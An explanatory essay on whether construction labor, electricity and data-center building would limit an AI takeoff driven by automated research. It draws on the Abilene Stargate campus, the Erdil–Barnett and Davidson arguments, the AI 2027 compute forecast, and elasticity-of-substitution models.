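# Construction labor, data centers and power as limits on an AI takeoff driven by research

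## What has to be built before AI gets more computing power

Modern AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set these numbers by training the program, which means running it on huge quantities of text, images or practice problems and adjusting the numbers slightly after each error. Training requires chips that can do an enormous amount of arithmetic. Developers also need chips to test new designs and to run the finished system for users. The field calls the computing power available for all this work "compute".

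In 2020 researchers at OpenAI reported that a language model's errors fall in a regular way as its developers add compute, data and parameters, a pattern they called scaling laws. The industry has since invested on the expectation that this pattern will continue. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) estimate that the compute behind notable AI models has grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010, and they attribute most of that growth to larger clusters of chips. Better algorithms helped too, and a large part of the dispute about what comes next is over how far they could improve AI without more chips.

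That dispute concerns a research-led takeoff, a rapid acceleration of AI progress that starts when AI systems automate AI research. The idea is that a system that can do a researcher's job can run as thousands of copies at once, and the improvements they find make it a better researcher. If better algorithms alone can sustain this feedback loop on a fixed stock of chips, the result is a software intelligence explosion. Otherwise, the research needs more chips, and someone has to build the factories that make them and the data centers that run them. In an industrial explosion, the physical counterpart, AI and robots would build more factories, chips and robots at an accelerating rate.

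### One campus, from order to operation

The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, is a well-documented example of the construction required. The developer Crusoe builds the campus, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. The plan is for eight buildings totaling about 4 million square feet, with 1.2 gigawatts (GW) of power (Crusoe, 2025). A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts (MW), somewhat more than the city of San Diego uses on average.

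Land and permits come first. *The Wild Wild West Of LEGO Datacenters* (Bontigui, Wen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that permitting typically takes 12 to 13 months and cannot overlap with construction. Permitting was faster for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, where the city's process was very short, according to the trade publisher ACP. Crews began clearing land there at the end of May 2024, according to *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a chronology that the research group Epoch AI assembled from satellite images, permits and company statements.

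Power has to be arranged at the same time or earlier. A developer that wants grid electricity applies to the utility and joins the interconnection queue, the list of projects waiting for permission to connect. In Northern Virginia the wait grew from two years to as much as seven, according to *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* by Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects. The alternative is on-site power, which is generated at the data center and has become common. SemiAnalysis (2026) counts more than 5 GW of it in the contracts Microsoft had signed so far that year.

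Crusoe used both grid power and gas. A 200 MW substation already on the site could power the first two buildings while crews built a 1 GW substation and a 360 MW gas plant. Satellite images in Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* show work on the gas turbines from December 2024 to January 2026, so crews built the power plant at the same time as the data halls. Lineworkers and electricians build the grid connection, and a gas plant also needs pipefitters and welders.

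Data center construction follows a fairly fixed order. Bontigui and colleagues divide the work on a conventional 50 MW building into four stages, which together take about 18 to 24 months after the permits are granted.

| Stage | Months | The work | Main trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groundwork | 4–6 | Grading, buried services, foundations | Equipment operators, concrete workers, laborers |
| Structure and shell | 2.5–4.5 | Frame, walls, roof | Ironworkers, crane operators, roofers |
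| Mechanical and electrical fit-out | 7–11 | Power and cooling systems | Electricians, pipefitters, welders, air-conditioning technicians |
| Commissioning | 3–8 | Starting and testing every system | Electricians, controls technicians, test engineers |

Builders have learned to put up a data center's shell quickly. Each Abilene building used roughly 672 factory-made wall panels, and crews hung 15 to 20 a day, making the building weathertight in under eight weeks.

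Fit-out takes longer and uses more skilled labor than any other stage. Power arrives at high voltage. Transformers step it down, switchgear routes it and cuts it off during a fault, batteries cover brief interruptions, and overhead metal bars carry it to the racks of chips. Electricians install and connect all of this equipment. Pipefitters install the loops that bring liquid to the chips and carry the heat out to chillers in the yard. Bontigui and colleagues estimate that this stage takes about 12,000 hours of on-site work per megawatt, or 600,000 hours for one 50 MW hall, with some 300 tradespeople working inside at the peak.

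The next step is to install the chips. Their racks are too heavy for the raised floors of older data centers and have to stand on concrete slabs (Fortune, 2026). At Abilene, Oracle began delivering racks in June 2025, when contractors still had three months of interior work scheduled. Epoch AI estimates that three months was enough to bring 50,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips into service in the first building.

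Testing comes last and is easy to underrate. Technicians start each system on its own, run it under load, then run all the systems together while simulating failures such as a dead pump or the loss of a utility feed. Factories can test individual units before shipping them, but the combined test has to happen on site, where the grid feed, generators and batteries are first connected.

Some steps must happen in order, but many others can run in parallel. Foundations precede walls, and the combined test has to wait for everything else. But a factory can wire complete power rooms while the site crew is still pouring concrete, and Bontigui and colleagues estimate that doing as much of this as possible cuts construction to between 12 and 18 months. The electrical contractor Rosendin made 60 percent of its electrical infrastructure off-site. Work on several buildings can also overlap. Epoch AI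 dates the first Abilene building to late September 2025, 16 months after land clearing, and the second to December. Two more followed around May 2026, behind their original schedule. Oracle said on September 10 that it had delivered six of the eight. It has given no date for the last two, but Epoch AI estimates that they began operating around November 1. By that estimate, all eight buildings took 29 months, less than twice as long as the first one alone.

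Building at that pace took more than 9,000 workers at Abilene at the peak, according to Bontigui and colleagues. Crusoe counted 7,000 a day, as reported in w.media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas*. Rosendin drew its workers for Abilene and a sister site from 37 states.

### The supply chain behind the campus

Every item on the site has a lead time, the interval between ordering it and being able to use it, and most items depend on another factory. Chips are made in factories called fabs, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the vast majority of the most advanced ones. Fabs print circuits onto silicon with lithography machines, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the kind that leading chips require. Producing more chips than existing fabs can make requires building new fabs, which are themselves large construction projects.

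Switchgear and transformers may take 12 to 18 months to arrive, according to Bontigui and colleagues. Cleanview reports waits as long as seven years for combined-cycle gas turbines, the efficient type that utilities prefer, and the three main manufacturers have said they do not plan to expand production much. The developer Crusoe turned instead to aeroderivative turbines, which are adapted jet engines. Other developers then did the same, until lead times for those turbines grew too.

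A site that relies on the grid still needs new power plants and transmission lines to be built. The plans for Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana originally included three gas plants. Blum (2026), in *Meta orders 10 gas-fired power plants for its Hyperion AI campus*, reports that Meta has since agreed to pay for ten, enough to power more than 5 million homes.

Power plants also take many workers to build. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, assumes about 5 person-years of skilled labor for each megawatt of data center, 6 for each megawatt of generation and 0.05 for each megawatt of transmission. A gigawatt campus with a gigawatt of new generation would then need 5,000 person-years for the campus, 6,000 for the power plants and 50 for the lines, so counting only the workers who build the campus would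 leave out about half of the labor. These are modeling assumptions, and the data center figure looks low, because 5 person-years is roughly 10,000 hours, less than Bontigui and colleagues allow for fit-out alone.

Data center developers compete for electricians and air-conditioning technicians with the firms that build power plants and transmission lines, according to Iacobacci (2026) in *Data Centre boom raises costs across Construction markets*. Developers can afford to outbid almost anyone for these workers, because wages are a small share of what a data center costs and delays are very expensive. Bontigui and colleagues value the chips' depreciation at about $500,000 per megawatt per month. At that rate, a single 103 MW building in Abilene loses its owner about $50 million for each month it stands idle and full of chips. Higher pay quickly draws workers from other projects, but it can't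 quickly add new ones, because apprenticeships in these trades take four to five years, according to CSIS.

### The scale in late 2026

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent $413 billion on capital projects in 2025, up from $224 billion in 2024, and projections for 2026 ranged from $600 to $700 billion (Quartz, 2026). After the first-quarter earnings reports, the four companies' plans for 2026 totaled $725 billion (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Not all of this money goes into AI, but AI accounts for the surge.

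The largest operating AI data center as of November 2026 is the campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts it at about 1,037 MW, ahead of Colossus 2 at 946 MW and Abilene at 824 MW. These figures cover computing hardware but not cooling, and Epoch AI expects about four in five of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

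In March 2025 the leading cluster, xAI's original Colossus, needed about 300 MW. The power record has more than tripled in 20 months, roughly in line with the longer trend. Pilz and colleagues found that between 2019 and 2025 the power needs of leading AI clusters doubled every year, while their performance grew by a factor of 2.5 a year. Performance has since grown faster, at least at single sites. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth by a factor of about 3.3 a year.

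Most of this growth has depended on new power supply. A cluster's performance is its power multiplied by the computation it gets from each watt. Pilz and colleagues found that power grew 2.0 times a year and computation per watt grew 1.34 times. The product is about 2.7, close to the 2.5 they measured directly. Without more power, better chips would have raised performance by about a third each year, compared with the actual 150 percent, and fabs would still have had to keep producing new chips. If the trend held, the leading cluster would need 9 GW by 2030. Pilz and colleagues thought power was the constraint most likely to stop the trend, although a company can also spread one training run over several sites.

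### What a shortage does

Suppose that in a given year a company can obtain chips that would use 1,000 MW, finished buildings for 700 MW and electricity for 500 MW. It can run only 500 MW of chips, because electricity is the binding constraint, meaning the input that limits the total. Ordering more chips or hiring more builders would not raise that total, but each extra megawatt of electricity would add a megawatt of working compute until electricity reached 700 MW and buildings became the limit. An input can also be the binding constraint because it arrives last. Bontigui and colleagues point out that a data center can't start work until its building, power and chips are all ready, so finishing the building eight months early doesn't help if the power still arrives on its original date.

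Unlike in the example, some inputs can partly replace others. More efficient chips, for instance, do the same work with less electricity. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another, with a higher value meaning easier replacement. When it is below 1, the scarcer input limits output no matter how much a company buys of the others. The same measure applies to AI research, where the inputs are human or AI researchers and the compute for their experiments.

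If physical work is the binding constraint, it matters which tasks are hard to automate. Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is the observation that perception and movement are harder to automate than formal reasoning, even though people find them easier. The AI forecaster Ege Erdil explains this by noting that evolution has had far longer to refine perception and movement. On this account, an AI system might do a mathematician's work well before a robot can pull cable through a crowded ceiling.

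Some writers conclude that construction will limit how fast AI progresses even after AI can do research, because adding computing power depends on trades that machines do poorly. Others reply that automated researchers can make rapid progress on existing chips, so a takeoff could be well under way before anyone needs a new building. A third group expects AI to speed up construction soon, first by directing human crews and later through robots, so that construction would limit progress only briefly.

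## The view that construction sets the pace of AI progress

Few authors argue outright that construction will set the pace of AI progress. The view combines claims that different people have defended separately, and it is easier to judge as a chain of premises:

1. AI improves through experiments as well as ideas, so adding researchers, human or artificial, speeds progress up only so far.
2. More experiments need more compute, which means more chips and more electricity.
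3. More chips and electricity require physical building: fabs, data centers, power plants and transmission lines.
4. Skilled trades do this building, and machines will take over their work later than they take over research.
5. Therefore, once AI can do research, its progress waits for the physical economy.

Erdil, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu defend the first three premises. Erdil and Besiroglu worked at Epoch AI before founding Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they have a commercial interest in the idea that AI will matter mainly through ordinary jobs. Erdil also defends much of the fourth premise, in an essay on Moravec's paradox that doesn't discuss data centers. He and Barnett reach a conclusion close to the fifth, except that in their account research depends on AI first spreading through the economy. Their essay doesn't mention construction trades.

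### Why research may need more chips

Erdil and Barnett's 2025 essay for Epoch AI, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, begins its case with the feedback loop behind a software intelligence explosion. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, but ideas also get harder to find, so the loop speeds up only if the research workforce grows fast enough to compensate. Epoch AI's earlier estimates for several kinds of software put the odds of such a speedup at about even, assuming that research effort is the only input.

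Erdil and Barnett think that assumption is probably wrong. In their view, progress also needs data from experiments, and research effort and experiments are complements, so more of one is worth little without more of the other. The loop would then speed up only until the researchers ran short of compute, after which someone would have to make and install more chips.

Their main evidence is that, among the kinds of software they compared, AI has had both the fastest growth in compute for experiments and the fastest improvement in algorithms, each by a factor of about three to four a year. Besiroglu told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *AGI is still 30 years away*, that the efficiency of older kinds of software improved by roughly 30 percent a year, about as fast as hardware did. He added that new AI methods tend to come from companies with many chips rather than from universities, and that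 several of the most important were ways to use more compute, including the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

This evidence is suggestive at best, because money and talent poured into AI over the same years and could have raised both growth rates. Patel objected that OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind with much less compute. Erdil replied that when two inputs are complements, either can be the one in short supply, and that a badly run company wastes its chips. The reply is fair, but it makes the claim harder to test, because the claim is then compatible with a company succeeding with few chips or failing with many.

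A better test would change one input a great deal and hold the other fixed. The closest evidence anyone offered in the interview was a survey by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who asked AI researchers how much progress they would make with a thirtieth of their compute. They guessed about a third of their usual progress, which suggests that research depends only moderately on compute. Erdil doubted that this applies to the whole industry, because a researcher with few chips still learns from what others discover with many. Besiroglu pointed out that some AI companies already give separate teams different amounts of compute and staff, and he would like them to publish the results. But he could learn little from those results about a company with far more researchers and the same chips.

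Without such data, Erdil and Barnett use economists' estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in American manufacturing, which is 0.7. If the same figure held in AI research, they write, a software takeoff would end before efficiency improved tenfold. They call their evidence low in quality and accept that the true value could be 1 or higher, in which case a shortage of compute would not necessarily stop the loop. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity from data on four AI companies and got different results from the two versions of their model.

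In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gives about a 10 percent chance that at some point in the next decade algorithmic progress runs ten times faster for at least a few consecutive months while the stock of compute no more than doubles. He describes his arguments against such a takeoff as "not very strong" and thinks it would be about as likely as not if they failed, which implies that he gives them roughly a one in five chance of failing. One argument that deserves more attention is that many improvements to AI software work only at large scale. If so, the rapid software progress of recent years, which happened while compute was growing quickly, is a poor guide to what researchers could achieve with a fixed stock of compute.

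### From more chips to a larger economy

Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that AI could also speed up the supply of chips, but they think this would happen only if companies deployed it throughout the semiconductor supply chain, and probably also in the industries that sell to it. This is how their argument moves from compute to broad automation, the spread of AI through most jobs.

They also argue that a company with a capable AI system should earn more by selling it to automate ordinary work across the economy than by using it for research. They estimate that research and development, public and private, accounts for only about 20 percent of the growth in American labor productivity since 1988. The country spends about 20 times as much on labor in general as on research labor. But these figures describe the whole economy, and an AI company's position is different because better algorithms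 improve everything it sells. It may therefore use its own systems for research first and recover the cost later.

Besiroglu dislikes the term "intelligence explosion" for a related reason. He told Patel that it is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Mechanical power surged, but farming, transport, finance, law and cities were also changing, and growth depended on the combination. Erdil gave the example of Thomas Edison, who tested many filaments before he had a light bulb worth selling. American homes around 1880 had no electricity, so he then had to build power plants and run lines to his customers.

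Patel countered that AI might not need the wider economy, because it could build a self-contained industrial city in the desert, a new Shenzhen whose robot factories make more robot factories. Erdil found this much more plausible than a takeoff through software alone, because physical inputs would be growing too. He still thought one city was too small, since chipmaking draws materials and parts from all over the world, and doubling or tripling that whole network would be very hard. But he accepted that the smallest workable production loop could be much smaller than the world economy, and argued only that using existing suppliers would be more efficient. On that reading, broad automation is the cheapest way to get more compute, but a government or company in a hurry might pay for narrower automation.

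Erdil also relies on compute when he forecasts that automating all remote work, meaning work that people can do from home, will take about 20 years. He sees about a 30 percent chance that it will happen within ten years. Besiroglu expects it around five years sooner than Erdil. In one of his calculations, Erdil assumes that AI will need at least as much compute as the brains of the people it replaces. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data center chips together could perform about 4 × 10²¹ operations per second. Erdil expects AI work to overtake human work in importance at around 10²⁶, which is 25,000 times that total and about ten times his estimate for all human brains combined.

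The increase averages about 66 percent a year over 20 years. If the whole stock grew 2.5-fold a year, the rate Pilz and colleagues found for leading clusters, the same increase would take 11 years. So the forecast depends heavily on how fast the industry can build. It also assumes that the world eventually spends $10 trillion a year on data center compute, about 14 times what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest in 2026.

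### Why the trades would come late

The fourth premise rests on Moravec's paradox. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) notes that the best AI systems already train with at least as much compute as a human brain uses by the age of 30, and on far more data, yet people still do many things better. Erdil infers that the brain has better algorithms for those things. Evolution can't have written the skills into our genes, because the genome holds about 400 megabytes of information and the brain's connections would take around 100 terabytes to store. Evolution could instead improve the brain's design and the way it learns.

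He expects this design to be best for tasks that are ancient, so that natural selection had time to work on them, and where doing better helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Perception and movement meet both conditions. Human abstract reasoning is too recent. Communication is old, but an animal gains little from communicating well with others that do it badly, so it faced little selection pressure until humans developed culture.

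Erdil therefore expects AI to take over software engineering and the abstract parts of scientific research early, explicitly including AI research. He expects plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons to be replaced later because their work demands dexterity, not because it is done in person. Teachers and pharmacists also work in person, but he thinks they need no complex motor skills.

He also proposes a rough test that compares the best people at a task with average people who have had equal training. The wider the gap, the less evolution has refined the ability and the sooner machines should learn it. A commenter on Erdil's essay objected that physical ability also varies enormously, as gymnasts and basketball players show. Another replied that those sports are modern, and that people differ much less at walking and running. The test is inconclusive for electricians, whose work combines ancient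 skills such as grasping and balancing with technical knowledge that takes years to learn.

Even if Erdil has the order right, the order doesn't determine the length of the gap. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) starts by quoting the opposing view, that robotics may well take longer but automating AI research is enough, because the automated researchers will then solve robotics and whatever else remains. Construction would hold AI back for long only if robotics stayed hard even with a huge number of AI researchers working on it, and an evolutionary argument can't settle whether it would.

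Erdil's two essays are also in some tension. In the one on Moravec's paradox, he predicts that the reasoning parts of AI research will be among the first tasks to be automated. In the Epoch AI essay, published a few months later, he and Barnett predict that research will be fully automated only after a large share of ordinary jobs. These predictions are compatible if reasoning is only a small part of research, and Erdil and Barnett try to show that it is. They took 14 tasks that a standard occupational survey lists for medical scientists and judged that abstract reasoning alone would suffice for six, including only one of the five most important.

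But medical scientists handle toxic materials and tissue samples, while AI researchers do nearly all their work on computers, so the example is weak evidence of how soon machines could do AI research. Their stronger argument is that any researcher has to plan long projects, coordinate with colleagues and decide what is worth trying.

Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, tries to add the paradox to economist Pascual Restrepo's model of economic growth. In the original model, computers can do any task with a finite amount of compute. The output of a task is L + Q/α, where L is human labor, Q is the compute assigned to the task, and α is the compute needed to replace one unit of labor. As compute grows, labor's share of income falls toward zero. Bara gives physical tasks a much higher α than mental ones, and makes it infinite for some essential tasks. Labor then keeps a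 fixed share of income however much compute there is.

Bara's result is about who gets paid, and it supports the construction argument less than it seems to. His model assumes a growth rate for compute, but the construction argument holds only if that rate depends on physical work. His central case also uses an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1, so physical labor slows growth but never caps it. If the two kinds of work have equal weight and nothing improves on the physical side, output still grows half as fast as compute.

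Bara's numerical example, in which computers take 92 years to reach the threshold for physical work, is unreliable. His introduction gives world AI compute as 10²² operations per second, but the example enters the same number as operations per year, which understates compute by a factor of about 32 million. With the correction, the wait falls to about six years, and machines could already have taken over all the mental work in the example.

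### The step from compute to construction trades

Even if the first three premises are true and plumbing is the last job machines learn, a shortage of tradespeople would hold AI back only if the trades were the binding constraint on new compute. The waits described earlier for gas turbines, grid connections and transformers suggest that other inputs often arrive last. But electricians, pipefitters and welders also build power plants and substations, so a labor shortage could be recorded as a delay in power. Distinguishing a labor shortage from delays in other inputs requires direct evidence on hiring, wages and the causes of delay.

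The supply of workers would also have to grow more slowly than demand. Developers can outbid other employers, train apprentices and move work into factories. These measures may be enough while the number of workers needed is modest, but they get harder as that number multiplies. Under the CSIS study's assumptions, a gigawatt of data center capacity with its own power generation takes about 11,000 person-years of skilled labor, so adding 10 GW in a year would take about 110,000. If annual additions doubled every year and the labor per gigawatt stayed the same, the workforce would have to double every year too.

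Erdil's 20-year forecast covers only remote work, so it doesn't apply to on-site jobs such as wiring a data hall. Yet he expects explosive growth to require more chips and physical capital as well as more thinking. If robots lag well behind AI remote workers, that growth would depend on human builders for some time after his forecast had come true, though he doesn't estimate how long.

The word "waits" in the fifth premise can also mislead, because a limit set by human construction crews could rule out a sudden jump and still allow very fast progress. The record for computing capacity at a single site has been growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year, and people have done nearly all the building. If the industry kept up that pace, AI researchers would have ten times as much compute in about two years.

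### What has changed since 2025

Several observations behind these essays are now out of date. When Erdil spoke to Patel, he said AI agents couldn't book a flight properly, though he expected them to manage it by the end of that year. He also said he had never seen a reasoning model produce a mathematical idea of even slight interest. According to The Next Web, in October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI warns that the unchecked results may contain errors, and proving theorems isn't the same as inventing new concepts. But it is no longer plausible that these systems only recombine what they have read.

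Agents can also work on longer tasks than the trend in the interview implied. Patel cited a finding from METR, a group that tests AI systems, that the length of tasks these systems can complete was doubling every seven months. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and later estimates are about four months. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that on software tasks whose results are easy to check, agents could handle work about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks. The author had expected a factor of four. A retrospective comment on *AI Timelines*, an earlier dialogue in which Erdil took part, also describes progress as substantially faster than in his median scenario.

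The same Redwood Research post also contains support for Erdil, who had objected that METR's tests use compact problems with clear scores, unlike real research. On tasks picked at random from AI companies' internal work, agents can complete only shorter jobs than they can on METR's tasks. Kirgis and colleagues found something similar in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). Agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who posed them rejected both results.

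Erdil and Barnett expected AI to transform a wide range of ordinary jobs before it could take over research, but that order looks doubtful so far. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February, although its own models made the ratings. Change has been slower across the wider economy. McKinsey found in *The state of AI in 2026* that the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on their earnings had stayed at 37 percent. Neither figure fully tests the prediction, because nobody has automated a researcher's whole job.

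Erdil's revenue forecast has fared worse. He used Nvidia's revenue to gauge how much work AI was doing, and estimated that automating all remote work would correspond to revenue of about $20 trillion a year. If revenue kept growing exponentially, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. But since early 2023, annualized revenue had grown linearly, by about $20 billion each quarter, and at that rate it would take centuries. He expected growth to fall between the exponential and linear paths.

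Nvidia's revenue was $96.2 billion in the quarter to July 26, 2026, 106 percent more than a year earlier, as Fortune reported in *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates*. That is an annual rate of about $385 billion, up from $187 billion a year earlier. The annual rate rose by an average of about $50 billion a quarter, two and a half times the increase on the straight line and close to the increase on the exponential path. Erdil said he would be surprised if AI revenue kept doubling for eight years, and a single year can't show that it will.

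He also noted that the AI industry earned only about $10,000 a year for each chip equivalent to Nvidia's H100, a figure that hadn't risen since ChatGPT appeared. The industry's revenue was then in the low tens of billions of dollars. By August 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI together had reached an annual rate of more than $105 billion, according to reports by Reuters and The Business Times. Revenue per chip has risen only if the number of chips grew more slowly than revenue. Besiroglu thought OpenAI had perhaps a 40 percent chance of reaching $100 billion a year. He said this wouldn't change his mind much but $500 billion would, and OpenAI has reached neither figure.

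Faster revenue growth weakens the case for a 20-year wait but not the claim that AI depends on compute, since Nvidia's revenue measures how much compute the industry is buying.

### The published reply

The most direct criticism of the first premise came within weeks, in Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), which argues that evidence from factories is a poor guide to AI research. In studies of manufacturing, the ratio of workers to capital typically changes by a factor of about two, whereas a takeoff would multiply research effort by many thousands. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, but not the effect of workers becoming smarter or thinking faster.

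Davidson also argues that research is limited by the number of experiments rather than by compute itself, and that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. A fixed stock of chips could therefore run more and more experiments. A skeptic might object that only experiments close in size to the largest AI systems are informative. Davidson replies that those systems have grown faster than the world's supply of compute, so the number of such experiments anyone could run has fallen over the past decade, yet algorithms kept improving. This doesn't fully answer Erdil's point about scale, because the largest experiments kept growing throughout that decade, and on a fixed stock of chips they would stop growing.

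There are also reasons to expect AI research to be automated before most other remote jobs. AI researchers are expensive, so replacing them pays even if the first capable systems cost a lot to run. A failed experiment usually does little harm, and few rules require a person to do the work. AI companies also hold detailed records of their own research, which they can use for training. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* warns that if these companies automate research first, AI could accelerate before most of the world knows what is happening. Erdil and Barnett instead expect waves of job losses to make the change obvious well in advance.

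The two sides differ less in their probabilities than in their arguments. Forethought gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that, despite any limits on compute, better software alone delivers the equivalent of 100,000 times more training compute in under a year. At the current rate of three to four times a year, that much software progress would take eight to ten years, so Davidson's speed-up is about as large as the one Erdil considers, though Davidson's would have to last longer. The bottom of Davidson's range matches Erdil's 10 percent, and Davidson says it is hard to know whether he really disagrees with Epoch AI.

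## The view that AI research can speed up on hardware already built

AI software has improved quickly for years, and each improvement lets the same chips do more. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask how far software progress could go if a company automated every task in AI research and then never received another chip.

Training an AI system takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so once training ends, the same chips can run many copies. Eth and Davidson estimate that the compute behind a leading system in 2025 could run hundreds of thousands of copies, each writing about ten words a second, and that the number will probably reach many millions within a few years. The first systems to match human researchers may think slowly, though. If a copy needs thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, 10 million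 copies amount to only a few thousand people. Eth and Davidson expect better software to remove that disadvantage soon afterwards. They estimate that software efficiency now doubles about every six months and suggest, as a rough figure, that an automated workforce could cut that to one or two months.

### When each improvement comes sooner than the last

An explosion requires more than a one-time jump in speed, and Eth and Davidson use a toy model to show what else it takes. Suppose the available chips can run one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month, and that the ideas in two papers double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the easy ideas are now gone and the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. The doubling after that takes 18 papers, which four researchers write in four and a half months. Progress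 slows because each doubling in efficiency doubles the workforce, but the next doubling takes three times as many papers.

Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers. Two researchers finish them in a month and a half, and every later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. The doubling times add up to eight months, at which point the arithmetic gives infinite efficiency. Physical limits would stop the process earlier, possibly after an enormous improvement.

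In general, whether progress speeds up depends on the returns to research effort, r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the first example r is about 0.6, and in the second it is about 1.7. Each doubling of software takes less time than the last if r is above 1 and more time if r is below 1, although progress can still be fast for a while in the second case. With r = 0.7 and a first doubling that takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in under a year. With r = 3 and the same first doubling, the second takes 19 days and the third 12.

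Researchers can estimate r from history by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth in the number of people working on it. For computer vision, Epoch AI's central estimate is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve satisfiability problems, a type of logic puzzle. Most of these values exceed 1, but they are calculated as if researchers produced all the progress. Compute for experiments was also growing over those years and contributed to the progress, so the estimates overstate what researchers could do without more chips.

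### How much construction AI 2027 assumes

The best-known scenario of a research-led takeoff is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. An AI company automates its research during 2027 and has vastly superhuman systems by the end of the year. The takeoff comes mainly from better algorithms, but the scenario doesn't hold hardware fixed. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, estimates the chip supply that the scenario assumes, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100.

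| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World stock of AI chips (million H100 equivalents) | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |
| Power for AI data centers (GW) | 9 | 15 | 29 | 62 |
| Spending on AI data centers (billion dollars) | 270 | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

Data centers would need 33 GW more in 2027 than in 2026, about as much as 27 campuses the size of the one in Abilene. Under the CSIS study's staffing assumptions, building that capacity and new power plants to supply it would take about 360,000 person-years of skilled labor. Dean expects some 50 GW of the 2027 total to be in the United States. He assumes that packaging and memory production capacity limit the supply of chips, then calculates the power those chips would need. He doesn't model the workforce that would build the sites.

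Early figures are somewhat below those Dean assumes. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put the world stock at more than 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026, drawing more than 10 GW. Dean assumes 18 million and 15 GW at the end of 2025. But the largest companies are planning for the scale he assumes. He has the leading AI company at about 10 GW by December 2027, and OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is in the low double digits of gigawatts, up from 1.9 GW in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

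More than half of the data center power in Dean's forecast comes online in 2027, the year of the takeoff, but research speeds up far more than compute grows. Between the first and last quarters of 2027, the leading company's compute roughly doubles, from 7 million to 15 million H100 equivalents, while Dean's multiplier for the pace of AI research rises from 4 to 2,000. A construction delay before 2027 could postpone the takeoff, but a delay late in that year would probably slow it little if software can advance that fast without much more hardware.

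Dean also accounts for the compute that experiments need. He has the company use only 6 percent of its compute to run automated researchers, because more of them would lack the compute to test their ideas. Experiments take 35 percent by late 2027, up from 4 percent in 2024, an allocation he describes as a best guess. A company could make that roughly ninefold increase in share without installing new chips. However, there may be less compute to shift to experiments than this suggests. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 already went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model.

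### The ceiling on research with fixed compute

Whether research could speed up 2,000-fold, or even tenfold, on a given stock of chips depends on how well researchers can substitute for compute. Economists often describe such a relationship with a constant-elasticity formula:

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is the compute available for research, and L is research labor, human or automated. All three are scaled to equal 1 today. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters relative to labor today. The exponent ρ sets how easily compute and labor can replace each other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ), so an elasticity below 1 means a negative ρ.

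If K stays at 1 and L grows without limit, a negative ρ makes L^ρ shrink toward zero, so Y approaches a^(1/ρ). With a = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, that limit is 0.5^(−5), or 32. Research could run at most 32 times faster than today, however many researchers the company added and however clever they were. The elasticity of 0.7 that Erdil and Barnett took from manufacturing gives ρ ≈ −0.43 and a cap of about 5.

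The table shows how quickly research would approach each cap, assuming equal weights.

| Elasticity | ρ | Speed-up with 100 times the labor | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.43 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 6.0 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.89 | −0.12 | 7.3 | 16 | 76 | about 325 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 32 | 1,000 | none |

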